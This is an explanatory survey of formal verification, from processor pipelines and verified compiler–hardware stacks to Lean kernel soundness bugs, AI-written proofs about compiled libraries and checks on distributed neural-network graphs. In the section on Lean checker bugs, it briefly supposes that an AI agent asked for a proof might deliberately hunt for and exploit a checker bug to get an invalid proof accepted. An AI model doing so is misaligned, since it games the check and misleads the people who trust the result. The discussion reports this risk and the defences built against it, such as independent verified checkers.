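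Programs can access only part of a processor's state, mainly the registers, the memory and the program counter, which holds the address of the next instruction. In the simplest case, the instruction set describes a processor that finishes each instruction before it starts the next. Compiler writers may rely on everything in the description, and chip designers may build any circuit that gives the same results.

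Some of these contracts now have formal versions. RISC-V International adopted a formal model of its instruction set as an official reference in 2020, according to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). The model is written in Sail, a language from which tools can generate both a simulator and definitions for proof assistants. Slides by Ploix (2026) describe how Arm mechanically translates its reference manuals into Verilog, a language for describing circuits, so that commercial tools can check processors against them.

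### Several instructions in flight

Most processors start an instruction before the previous one has finished, a technique called pipelining. Take a small circuit that spends three clock cycles on each instruction. It fetches the instruction in the first cycle, computes the result in the second and writes the result to a register in the third. The registers start as r1 = 5, r2 = 2, r3 = 3 and r4 = 4, and the program is:

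1. r2 = r1 + 1
2. r3 = r2 + r2
3. r4 = r3 + r1

After two cycles, the circuit has fetched instructions 1 and 2 and computed 6, the value for r2, but hasn't written anything to a register. The program counter already points to instruction 3. Under the instruction set, this program never reaches such a state, because r2 is 6 and r3 is 12 when it reaches instruction 3. A state relation that requires equal registers and equal program counters therefore fails.

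In *Automatic Verification of Pipelined Microprocessor Control* (1994), Burch and Dill found a way to compute the matching state. Almost all processors have an input that blocks new instructions while those already in the pipeline continue. If this input stays on for long enough, the pipeline empties, or "flushes". The matching state is the contents of the registers, memory and program counter after a flush. The flush is calculated in the proof, so the real processor doesn't have to perform it.

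In the example, the flush takes two cycles. In the first, the circuit writes 6 to r2 and computes instruction 2. The 6 does not reach r2 in time for this computation, so the circuit takes it directly from the waiting result, which is called forwarding. In the second cycle, the circuit writes 12 to r3.

The proof then has to show that one normal cycle of the circuit, in which it fetches instruction 3, agrees with one step of the instruction set. There are two routes to compare:

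| | r1 | r2 | r3 | r4 | Still in the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit after two cycles | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 for r2, instruction 2 |
| Route A: flush | 5 | 6 | 12 | 4 | Nothing |
| Route A: execute instruction 3 under the instruction set | 5 | 6 | 12 | 17 | Nothing |
| Route B: one normal cycle | 5 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 12 for r3, instruction 3 |
| Route B: flush | 5 | 6 | 12 | 17 | Nothing |

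Both routes end in the same state. If α(*q*) is the visible state after flushing the circuit from state *q*, the general condition is

α(next_circuit(*q*)) = next_instruction-set(α(*q*)) for every *q*.

This is a simulation proof that matches each clock cycle of the circuit (the lower layer) with a step of the instruction set (the higher layer).

The flush can't hide a bug, even though it uses the circuit that may contain it. Suppose the designer forgot forwarding. During the flush on route A, instruction 2 reads the old r2 and computes 2 + 2 = 4, so the matching state is wrong. Instruction 3 then gives 4 + 5 = 9. On route B, instruction 3 also reads the old r3 and gives 3 + 5 = 8. The results differ, so the proof fails. More generally, flushing an empty pipeline changes nothing. If the condition holds everywhere, a processor that starts empty, executes *n* instructions and then flushes must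 therefore end in the state that the instruction set prescribes.

Burch and Dill's program treats the contents of the registers as unknowns instead of trying particular numbers. It replaces addition with a symbol *f*, assuming only that equal inputs give equal outputs. Both routes must then give the same expression for r4, here *f*(*f*(*a*, *a*), r1) with *a* = *f*(r1, 1). One check covers every word size, number of registers and arithmetic operation. For DLX, a teaching processor with a five-stage pipeline, the check took under 66 seconds and needed no invariant. When Burch and Dill put a bug into the forwarding logic, the program found counterexamples in about eight seconds.

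A pipeline sometimes has to wait, for instance for a value from memory, and the instruction set takes no step in that cycle. A circuit that waited forever would then pass the test, just as a compiler that deleted an endless loop could pass. Burch and Dill therefore check separately that the pipeline makes progress. They also found that DLX does not match its specification if a program overwrites an instruction that the pipeline has already fetched. They avoided the problem by giving instructions and data separate memories. The method could not yet handle interrupts and memory systems, which they call a rich source of bugs.

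### Arithmetic units

Representing the adder by the symbol *f* does not show that it adds correctly. For arithmetic, the specification is exact and undisputed. The floating-point standard requires a division to return the exact quotient, rounded to a number that the format can hold. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible pairs of 64-bit inputs, so tests can cover almost none of them.

In 1994, the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. The quotient 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 is about 1.33382, but the Pentium returned about 1.33374. The error cost Intel $475 million.

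The Pentium computed quotients in base 4, one digit at a time, with digits from −2 to 2. If *p* is the current remainder and *d* the divisor, each step looks up a digit *q* in a table and computes the next remainder:

*p*′ = 4*p* − *qd*.

This works as long as *p* stays between −2*d*/3 and 2*d*/3, which is the invariant. If *d* = 3, the limit is 2. When *p* = 1.9, the digit 2 gives a new remainder of 7.6 − 6 = 1.6, within the limit. A few entries in the Pentium's table held 0 where they should have held 2. With the digit 0, the remainder is 7.6. The next step multiplies it by 4 to get 30.4, and even the largest digit subtracts only 6, so the remainder can't return to the allowed range. An attempt to prove the invariant would have failed at exactly those entries.

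According to *FormalRTL* (2026), engineers usually write a reference model of such a unit in C or C++ and use a commercial equivalence checker to prove that the circuit design is equivalent to it. The checker looks for an input on which the two give different outputs, much as seL4's checker does for C and machine code. If the unit is a plain function from inputs to outputs, nobody has to supply an invariant. But the proof only shows that the circuit matches the reference model, so if the model has a fault, the circuit has it too.

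### Model checking instead of interactive proof

A whole processor keeps state between cycles, so its proof usually needs invariants. For a small processor, a model checker, which searches a system's states, can still do most of the proof automatically. Ploix and colleagues used one on CHERIoT-Ibex, a Microsoft processor for embedded devices. Its pointers are hardware-enforced capabilities. Each carries the bounds of the memory it may access and a set of permissions, and a program can narrow these but never widen them.

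Observable behaviour here is the processor's traffic with memory. Ploix and colleagues proved that this traffic always matches what the Sail specification prescribes, if the processor and the specification start in the same state. They found around 30 bugs. The security of the whole design depends on the rule that programs can't widen a capability, and four of the bugs broke that rule.

Most of the proofs use *k*-induction. The checker shows that a property holds for the first *k* cycles, and that whenever it has held for *k* cycles in a row, it also holds in the next. As with the page allocator's cached count, the second part can fail because of a state that never occurs in a real run. Engineers study the counterexample to find an invariant that excludes that state. For example, CHERIoT-Ibex stores bounds in a compressed form and caches two correction terms needed to unpack them, so the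 proof needs an invariant that the cached terms are correct. Language models can now propose invariants, as *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes, but the formal tool still checks whether they hold.

CHERIoT-Ibex is a small design, with three pipeline stages, no branch predictor and no cache of its own. Interactive proof is still useful for larger designs and for theorems that cover a whole family of designs. *Formal Verification of an Out-of-Order Multiprocessor* (Lee and Kang, 2026) proves a RISC-V design correct for any number of cores and any buffer sizes. Each core may execute instructions out of order, and programs can observe the reordering. Suppose `x` and `y` start at 0, one core writes 1 to `x` and then to `y`, and another reads `y` and then `x`. The second core can get 1 for `y` and 0 for `x`, although no interleaving of the two programs in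 their written order gives this result. The RISC-V instruction set permits this result, so the specification has to describe such reorderings.

Lee and Kang split the proof in two. They first prove that an out-of-order core refines a core that executes one instruction at a time, and then that any number of these simpler cores, connected to a shared memory, refine the instruction set. The second proof doesn't have to deal with out-of-order execution inside a core. Lee and Kang designed the circuit, specifications and invariants, and AI agents wrote most of the proofs. The theorem assumes an abstract memory, so it doesn't cover caches, and the cores lack some features of fast commercial processors, such as starting several instructions in the same cycle.

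### From an application to a circuit

In 1989, Computational Logic, Inc. (CLI) in Texas published the first stack of proofs from a programming language down to logic gates. Its theorem covers programs in a small Pascal-like language that run without errors and fit in the machine. If one compiles such a program, loads it into the processor and runs the gates for enough cycles, the memory contains the results that the language prescribes. *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (Lööw, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes the limits of this stack. Its languages had no input or output, one of the stack's architects called them too simple for practical use, and the verified compilers could not run on the verified processor.

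Lööw and colleagues removed these limits. They built a simple processor called Silver and connected it to CakeML, a verified compiler for a functional programming language. One of their examples is a program that counts words. The final theorem has three main assumptions:

- The input is no longer than about 5 megabytes.
- The memory and the other devices around the processor behave as modelled.
- At the start, the memory contains the compiled program, the code for system calls and the input.

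Then, from some clock cycle onwards, the circuit has halted and output the correct number of words. If the program runs out of memory, the circuit may have output only the beginning of the answer.

The proof combines the CakeML compiler's theorem with one about the Silver processor, which matches any number of instruction-set steps with some number of the circuit's clock cycles. The processor theorem doesn't specify what the circuit does between those matching points, so a separate proof was needed to show that nothing visible changes after the program halts. The same method works for the CakeML compiler itself, which runs on Silver. Silver has no pipeline, and compiling a one-line program on it takes about four hours, compared with two to three seconds on an Intel processor.

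In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) verified a controller that switches a light bulb on and off in response to network packets. It uses the RISC-V instruction set, a pipelined processor and realistic device drivers. They proved that every sequence of inputs and outputs the processor can produce while running the controller's code is the beginning of a permitted sequence, in which the controller starts up and then changes the light only when a valid command arrives. This is a safety guarantee, so a controller that never did anything would also meet it.

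In all three stacks, the layers in the middle disappear from the final theorem:

| Stack | Layers that disappear | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| CLI | Assembly language, instruction set | The model of the gates, the initial contents of memory |
| CakeML on Silver | CakeML's semantics, the compiler's intermediate languages, Silver's instruction set | The semantics of Verilog, the tool that turns Verilog into a chip configuration, the chip and its memory, a script that loads the program and handles output |
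| Light bulb | The C-like source language, the compiler, the RISC-V instruction set | The model of the circuit, the tools that turn it into hardware, the initial contents of memory, the attached devices |

Each stack also depends on its proof checker. A mistake in a layer that no longer appears in the final theorem can't make that theorem false, which is also why seL4's developers no longer have to trust their semantics of C. Silver's assumptions replace trust in an operating system, its tools for loading programs and an unverified commercial processor, though the list may look long.

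Later work has widened the range of software in such stacks. Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues (2024), in *Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server*, proved a single theorem about all the software on a small server that changes one bit when it receives an authenticated message. They used different languages and proof methods for different parts, but machine code is the only language in the theorem's statement.

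### Why proved parts don't fit together

Erbsen argues in *Foundational Integration Verification of Diverse Software and Hardware Components* that proofs of neighbouring layers don't rule out bugs between them, because it is very hard to specify a component correctly in isolation. For example, a compiler proof might assume that memory outside the program never changes during a system call, while the proof of the system call guarantees only that it returns the right value. The two theorems can't be combined, even though both are true. Erbsen recommends proving both layers against the same interface, then proving a theorem about the whole system that doesn't mention the interface.

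Connecting CakeML to Silver exposed several such problems in CakeML, which already had a complete proof. Part of the compiler theorem's assumptions, about pointer alignment, was inconsistent. No machine could satisfy it, and a theorem guarantees nothing when its assumptions are impossible to meet. The mistake was easy to fix, but nobody found it until somebody tried to prove the assumption for a real machine. Lööw and colleagues also had to strengthen the invariants for system calls, because the old ones did not ensure that memory belonging to other code stayed unchanged.

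Another problem was that the theorem allowed programs to run out of memory, and CakeML had treated failed startup checks the same way, so a program that stopped immediately still satisfied the theorem. The first programs on Silver did this because the memory layout was slightly wrong. Lööw and colleagues report that the setup took much more work than they expected.

Unverified software has the same difficulty. In *Escaping the Quicksand*, Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) give an example from GCC, where one part of the compiler assumes that it matters which object a pointer came from, and a later part treats pointers as plain integers. These assumptions permit different optimisations. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod think people learn how to phrase a specification only when they try to connect it to others, so they expect that isolated projects will not produce parts that fit together later. *Interaction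 Tree Semantics for RISC-V* (2026) tries to avoid the problem by using one semantics for both the compiler and the hardware. The project used it to check a compiler's reordering of instructions and to prove that a hardware arithmetic unit implements the integer operations correctly.

### Below the gates

The lowest layer in these proofs consists of bits that change when a clock ticks, but the voltages in a real circuit change continuously. Engineers connect the two by assigning a range of voltages to each bit value. In a circuit that runs at 1 volt, for example, anything below 0.3 volts might count as 0 and anything above 0.7 volts as 1. Each gate turns an input in these ranges into an output closer to 0 or 1 volt. Small errors therefore shrink at every gate instead of adding up, which is why a refinement proof about bits can apply to a circuit whose devices are imprecise.

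The rule holds only under the right physical conditions. A gate needs time to settle, and if the clock runs too fast, the circuit stores a value before it is ready. Radiation can flip a stored bit, and so can an attack called Rowhammer. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, and a program that accesses one row of memory very often can drain the charge from neighbouring rows that it has no permission to access.

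Suppose the page allocator's word is 0100, so that only page 2 is free, and Rowhammer flips a bit, changing the word to 0110. The next request gets page 1, which is already in use. The refinement proof is correct, but it assumes that memory changes only when an instruction writes to it. Heiser says of seL4 under such conditions that "all bets are off". Error-correcting memory can repair many of these flips, but finding out how many requires measurements on real chips.

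## Errors found in verified systems

People keep finding bugs in systems that have machine-checked proofs. So far the bugs have had four causes: the specification was wrong, the proof relied on a false assumption about the layer below, a component had no proof, or the proof checker accepted an invalid proof. In the first three cases, the system fails even though the theorem is true.

### Random tests on CompCert

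Yang and colleagues tested CompCert with the same kind of random programs that had exposed bugs in every other compiler they tried, and at first it also produced wrong code. One test evaluated `-1 <= (1 && x)`, where `x` is unsigned. In C, `1 && x` is a signed integer, either 0 or 1, so the expression should evaluate to 1. The code from CompCert's PowerPC version returned 0, as if the comparison were unsigned and −1 had become the largest unsigned value.

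This bug and five similar ones were in the front end. At the time, CompCert's proof started from Clight, and unproved code translated C into Clight. Leroy extended the proof to cover this translation, partly because of the bug reports.

Another problem was a false assumption about the layer below. For a function with a very large stack frame, CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction with the offset −44,432. The instruction has only 16 bits for the offset, so the lowest value it can hold is −32,768. CompCert's semantics of PowerPC assembly did not include this limit and therefore treated the instruction as valid. The assembler rejected it, so this mistake never produced a wrong program.

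Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code bugs in its proved optimisation passes, although they found such bugs in the corresponding part of every other compiler they tested. Testing can't show that there are none, but the same method found hundreds of bugs elsewhere, so the result is good evidence that the proof prevented such bugs.

### Unproved code around a verified core

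In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, which each have a verified core that coordinates data across several machines. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unproved code that connects the core to the network, the disk and the operating system. Three were in specifications. Two were in the verification tools, and one of these could make a tool report success after the prover had crashed. They found no bugs in the verified protocols.

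Chapar's proof, for example, relied on the network never delivering a message twice. But the underlying code sent messages over UDP, an internet protocol that can deliver duplicates, and a duplicate could make the stored data inconsistent. Fonseca and colleagues then wrote tests for the boundaries between proved and unproved code, and these tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

The bugs that the seL4 Foundation fixed in version 17.0.0, in autumn 2026, were also in unproved code. Some were in kernel configurations that nobody has verified, including all those that run on several cores. Others were in parts of verified configurations that the proofs don't cover. Anthropic reported a number of the bugs. Some of the changes affect security, and the Foundation recommends that users upgrade.

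Unproved parts of a kernel run with the same privileges as the proved parts, so a bug there can undermine everything else. A bug in the startup code, for example, could mean that the theorems don't apply to the running system at all. The proofs make an audit easier, because the auditors can concentrate on the unproved code.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

seL4's chain of proofs begins with the abstract specification in Isabelle/HOL, but programmers who use the kernel read its reference manual, which is in English. Sison points out that nobody has proved that the specification behaves as the manual describes. If the specification returned a message in the wrong register, C code that did the same would pass the refinement proof, and programs written from the manual would fail. This is a missing proof, not a known bug.

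Verifying a program that runs on seL4 requires knowing exactly what each system call does for the caller. The usual specification is a Hoare triple, which specifies that if one condition holds before the call, another holds after it. For `seL4_Recv`, which a program can use to wait for a signal, a triple might specify that if a signal is waiting, the call returns it and changes nothing the caller expects to stay the same. Researchers have verified the main loop of the seL4 Microkit, a framework for building systems on the kernel, by assuming triples like this one, so the Microkit proof doesn't yet connect to the kernel proof.

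Even when a signal is already waiting, Sison's group had to prove new and more specific facts about the kernel. The case where no signal is waiting is harder. The kernel suspends the caller, and the call returns only after another program sends a signal. What looks like one call to the programmer involves several entries into the kernel:

1. The first program calls `seL4_Recv`, and the kernel suspends it.
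2. Any number of unrelated system calls and interrupts follow.
3. Another program calls `seL4_Signal`, and the kernel wakes the first program.

The proof has to combine these into a single triple, which requires showing that nothing in step 2 disturbs what the first program relies on. Sison knows of no earlier kernel verification that did this for a call that waits for another program. The closest is CertiKOS, whose developers verified a call that waits for input or output. Sison's group has almost finished its proofs for a few cases.

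Mathematicians have the same difficulty with theorem statements. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof assistant Lean, gives a false version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right: for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody can prove a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the intended one is harder to notice. In October 2026 OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem of the paper it accompanies. OpenAI never said that it did, but someone who knows only that Lean accepted the code could easily assume it does.

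Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. In the company Axiom's Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the definitions needed for the statement take up about 5,600 lines. Xena reports that nobody seems to have carefully checked the ones defining the sporadic groups.

### Bugs in the Lean proof checker

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel, which checks every proof, accepted the disproof even though it was invalid. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows.

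De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces a bug in Lean's kernel to phantom parameters, which are parameters of a data type that none of its fields mentions. When one type occurs inside the definition of another, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. Phantom parameters disappeared from this auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked their contents, which could include an ill-formed expression. Lean's ordinary input language catches such expressions first, so exploiting the bug requires writing a program that passes the definition directly to the kernel. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan reported the bug.

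A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, also accepted the invalid proof. Nanoda did check the parameter, but that version had an unrelated bug that made it wrongly accept the hidden expression.

Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, sees this as evidence against Lean's practice of storing complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Paulson, who created Isabelle, argues that this design makes the kernel large and therefore more likely to contain bugs, and he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel missed. De Moura replies in effect that the false proof needed two separate bugs in two programs. De Moura has better evidence on this point, because an AI system from OpenAI later found other mistakes in Lean's kernel and nanoda caught all of them.

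AI is making such bugs easier to find. Lean's developers fixed three more soundness problems after adversarial testing with AI, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). Ilunga (2026) reports in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* that he and his colleagues found a bug in Lean's function for extracting part of a string while testing AI code review. The kernel's rules were not at fault, but they were able to use the bug to make Lean display check marks next to a nonsensical proof.

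Monniaux and Boulmé argued that bugs in Coq's kernel were not a worry for CompCert because the developers would have to hit one by accident. This argument is weaker when an AI agent is told to produce a proof, because the agent might search for a bug on purpose. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, says he has not yet seen an agent do this unless someone asked it to.

Breitner responded by supervising Claude as it wrote con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs, and proved it consistent. The theorem, as de Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), is that every collection of definitions and proofs that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. Since "False" can't be true in any model, con-leche can't accept a proof of it. The theorem assumes that set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked the theorem's proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle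 have let a mistake through.

Con-leche also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime. To reduce the risk from bugs in either, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the result, con-ron, refines con-leche's checking algorithm, so con-ron inherits the guarantee. The two programs depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to contain the same bug. Lean users can now run one command to recheck a proof with the official kernel and four others, including con-leche and con-ron.

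The extra safety adds little running time. On Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, con-leche executes about 30 per cent fewer instructions than the official kernel. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### Claude's proofs about 123 libraries

Checkers matter more as AI writes more of the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing open-source software, which means testing it with enormous numbers of generated inputs. Each test needs a small program that passes the input to the library.

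The specifications came from fuzz tests, which look for inputs that make a program crash. The corresponding theorem is that no such input exists. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) states the property that, for every input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude proved this for 239 entry points, the places where a test program calls into a library.

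The proofs are about RISC-V machine code. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), they total about 180 million lines of Rocq, or roughly 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. Those 600,000 lines are three times the length of the original seL4 proof. While trying to prove the theorems, Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used XML parsing library.

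What the theorems leave open follows from the way they are phrased:

- **Correct results.** A library that misread every file but always exited normally would satisfy the specification.
- **Other ways in.** The proofs cover the chosen entry points. An application may call functions that the test program never reaches, or call the same ones in a different order.
- **Other binaries.** If someone compiles the same source code for an x86 laptop, the result is a different program, and the theorem does not apply to it.
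- **The environment.** The proofs assume that a RISC-V processor and Linux behave as the model describes.

Recent work is already reducing some of these limits. Where a written standard exists, a proof can cover results as well as crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to RFC 1950, the standard for that compression format. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof from a separate project that covers a Linux process running an x86 program together with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems.

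### What cheap proofs fix

Like the proof of seL4's machine code, Claude's proofs don't depend on a compiler or on the semantics of a source language. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, adds that one model of the processor then serves for programs in any language. But people still have to trust that model, the model of Linux, the proof checker and the statement of the theorem. Cheaper proofs help unequally with the four kinds of failure:

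| What failed | Examples | What cheaper proofs change |
|---|---|---|
| A component had no proof | CompCert's front end; code outside seL4's proofs | Developers can afford to verify it |
| An assumption about the layer below was false | CompCert's PowerPC offsets; Chapar's network | Verifying the lower layer exposes the mistake, but the physical hardware remains an assumption |
| The checker was unsound | Lean's phantom parameters | Developers can verify the checker and add independent ones |
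| The specification was wrong | The misstated version of Fermat's Last Theorem | Attempted proofs expose some false statements, but people still have to judge whether a true one is what they wanted |

Good tools can reduce how much people must check by hand. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of compiled code for Signal, the encrypted messaging protocol. One property is forward secrecy, which means that stealing the current keys does not reveal past messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, but the result rests on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor semantics, which a team of experts can read. The experts also need to know which program the theorem covers, because the proofs apply to a test program for one-to-one conversations, not all of Signal's library (EconoTimes,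 *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

A proof about an AI-written model of a program gives a weaker guarantee than a proof about the program's code. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) describe how Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude write a formal model of a software kit, mostly in Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They consider the bugs real and the method useful, but the proofs are only about the model. Without a refinement proof linking the model to the actual code, the code may still contain bugs that the model lacks.

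When proofs took years, others could reasonably assume that a "formally verified" system had a worthwhile specification, because researchers had staked their reputations on it, reviewers had read it, and later projects had built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of software described this way perhaps a thousandfold, far beyond what those checks were designed for. He wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they proved, what they proved them about, and what they trusted.

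He doubts that some software can be completely specified. He compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Seat designers work from guidelines and customers' wishes, but they have no formula for a good seat.

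## From a network's equations to running code

A refinement proof needs an exact semantics at each layer, and a neural network seems to have one already. If *h*ₖ₋₁ is the list of activations that enter layer *k*, the layer computes

*h*ₖ = φ(*W*ₖ*h*ₖ₋₁ + *b*ₖ),

where *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ hold the layer's weights and φ is a simple function such as max(0, *x*). Applying the layers in turn gives exactly one output for every input. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, define a network this way, as a function on real numbers, and so do most tools that prove properties of networks. But no computer evaluates this function. Real numbers can have infinitely many digits, and large models usually run on numbers of 16 bits or fewer.

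### The order of additions

The 16-bit format bfloat16 keeps about eight binary digits of each number. It can represent 256 and 258 but not 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256. As a result,

(256 + 1) − 256 = 0, but (256 − 256) + 1 = 1.

Larger formats have the same problem, but at larger numbers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the same example for 64-bit numbers, where it occurs at 2⁵³.

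A single neuron may add up thousands of products. To save time, a graphics processor (GPU) splits the sum among many small units and combines their partial results. The split can depend on the chip, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs the GPU processes together). The same weights can therefore give slightly different outputs for the same input on two machines, or even on the same machine.

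Szász and colleagues write *r*(*x*; *E*) for the set of outputs a network can produce for input *x* in environment *E*, where *E* covers the number format, the hardware, the libraries and the order of operations. This semantics is also exact, and refinement works well even though it allows more than one output. The order of additions is the same kind of choice as the order in which a C program evaluates `f() + g()`. If the specification allows every order, a program that always uses one order refines it exactly, and anything proved for all orders holds for that program.

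Proving a property for every order of addition is hard. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the largest or smallest result is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast for every sum. Adding the numbers in order of size doesn't always produce either one.

The alternative is to fix the order. *Unlocking Stable On-Policy RL on TPU with Bitwise-Zero Train–Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google's engineers did this for reinforcement learning. There, one program generates text with the model and another uses that text to adjust the weights. Even with identical weights, the two programs could give different probabilities to the same token (a word or part of a word), which can destabilise training. The engineers used low-level routines whose result for one input doesn't depend on the rest of the batch, and the two programs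 then agreed to the last bit.

### Proving that two computation graphs agree

Many errors in running networks come from bugs in the code rather than from rounding. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers divide each layer among many devices. Suppose a neuron has the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the weights 5, 6, 7 and 8. One device computes 1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17, another computes 3 × 7 + 4 × 8 = 53, and a communication step adds the two to get 70. If a programmer forgets that step, the program doesn't crash, but one device continues with 17 and the other with 53.

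*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) counted 79 bugs of this general kind in the records of three training systems. Developers and users needed months of discussion to pinpoint one of them. Comparing outputs is a poor way to find such bugs because rounding makes the distributed results differ from the original ones, so a small error can look like noise.

The tool, also called TrainVerify, avoids the noise by comparing the two programs over the real numbers. It represents each program as a graph whose nodes are operations and whose edges carry data. One graph describes a complete round of training, including the weight update, on a single imaginary device, and the other describes the same round on many devices. The tool also keeps a record, called lineage, of how the data on the many devices makes up each piece of data in the single-device graph. The pieces on the devices may be copies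 of it, parts to join end to end, or partial results to add, like 17 and 53.

The lineage is a state relation, and no one has to work it out separately because the framework that split the data can record how it did so. TrainVerify divides both graphs into matching stages. For each stage, an SMT solver checks that if the inputs are related as the lineage prescribes, the outputs are too. As in any simulation proof, each stage restores the relation exactly, so the number of stages doesn't matter. The stages can also be checked in parallel, since each check may assume the results of earlier stages as long as all the checks eventually succeed.

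A single stage can still involve millions of numbers, far too many for a solver. But every entry in the product of two matrices comes from the same formula, applied to different numbers. TrainVerify therefore checks a tiny version of each stage, and Lu and colleagues prove that the result extends to the full size. The tiny version must keep at least two terms in each sum, because a single term would leave no addition to check. With these methods they verified training plans for Meta's Llama 3 (405 billion weights) and DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion). The largest took up to half a day to verify.

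In *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks*, Zulkifli, Zhou and colleagues (2025) consider solvers too slow and fragile for everyday use. Their tool, Scalify, applies rewriting rules to both graphs until the outputs are the same expression or no rule helps further. When a model repeats a layer, the tool reuses the earlier result. Scalify verified the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 within minutes on an ordinary machine, detected 17 of 19 known bugs, and found five previously unknown ones in Amazon's software.

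One bug they discuss concerns data layout. Swapping the rows and columns of a table with rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 gives the rows 1 4, 2 5 and 3 6. Reading the numbers in order and refilling a table of the new shape gives 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6 instead. Both results have three rows and two columns, so later operations accept either, and a program that uses the wrong one runs normally but produces meaningless results.

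Comparing two independently written programs is harder, because no framework has recorded how their data correspond. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares models in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which many people treat as the reference, with the same models in vLLM, a program built to run them fast. The tool runs both versions and looks for intermediate values that nearly match. It uses each match to generate a candidate rule, for example that one program stores a table of weights with rows and columns swapped, and then tries to establish that the rule holds in general. It found 10 of 13 known bugs and eight new issues that the developers confirmed.

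The tool proves the rules that a solver can handle. But vLLM computes attention, the step in which a language model combines information from different tokens, in a single routine that solvers can't analyse, so the tool only tests the rule for that routine on random inputs. If the argument for a whole model uses this rule, its conclusion is no stronger than those tests.

TrainVerify leaves similar gaps. It assumes that the routines on each chip and the communication libraries are correct. Some systems also approximate on purpose to reduce communication, for example by limiting which devices a token's data can be sent to. Users can have TrainVerify replace such an approximation with the exact calculation before it checks the plan, but the theorem then applies to a different plan from the one that runs.

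Below the graph, a tensor compiler turns each operation into instructions for a particular chip. If its designers wanted a theorem like CompCert's, they would have to choose which semantics to preserve. If they chose real-number semantics, the compiler could reorder any sum, but the theorem wouldn't cover the chip's floating-point output. Choosing floating-point semantics would cover that output but rule out most reordering, unless the specification left the order open. CompCert preserves floating-point results, so it could compile a small network written in C to assembly with a fixed order of additions. But the code it generates is slowest on matrix calculations, which are most of a network's work.

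### Quantised networks

Engineers often convert trained weights to small integers, a step called quantisation, so that a model needs less memory and runs faster. If the integers count multiples of 0.01, for example, the weight 0.537 becomes 54, which stands for 0.54. No weight changes by more than 0.005, but if a neuron has 1,000 inputs of size 1, its sum can change by as much as 5. If the rounding errors are independent, a typical change is only about 0.09. A proof that covers every case has to allow for a change of 5 unless it uses the actual weights.

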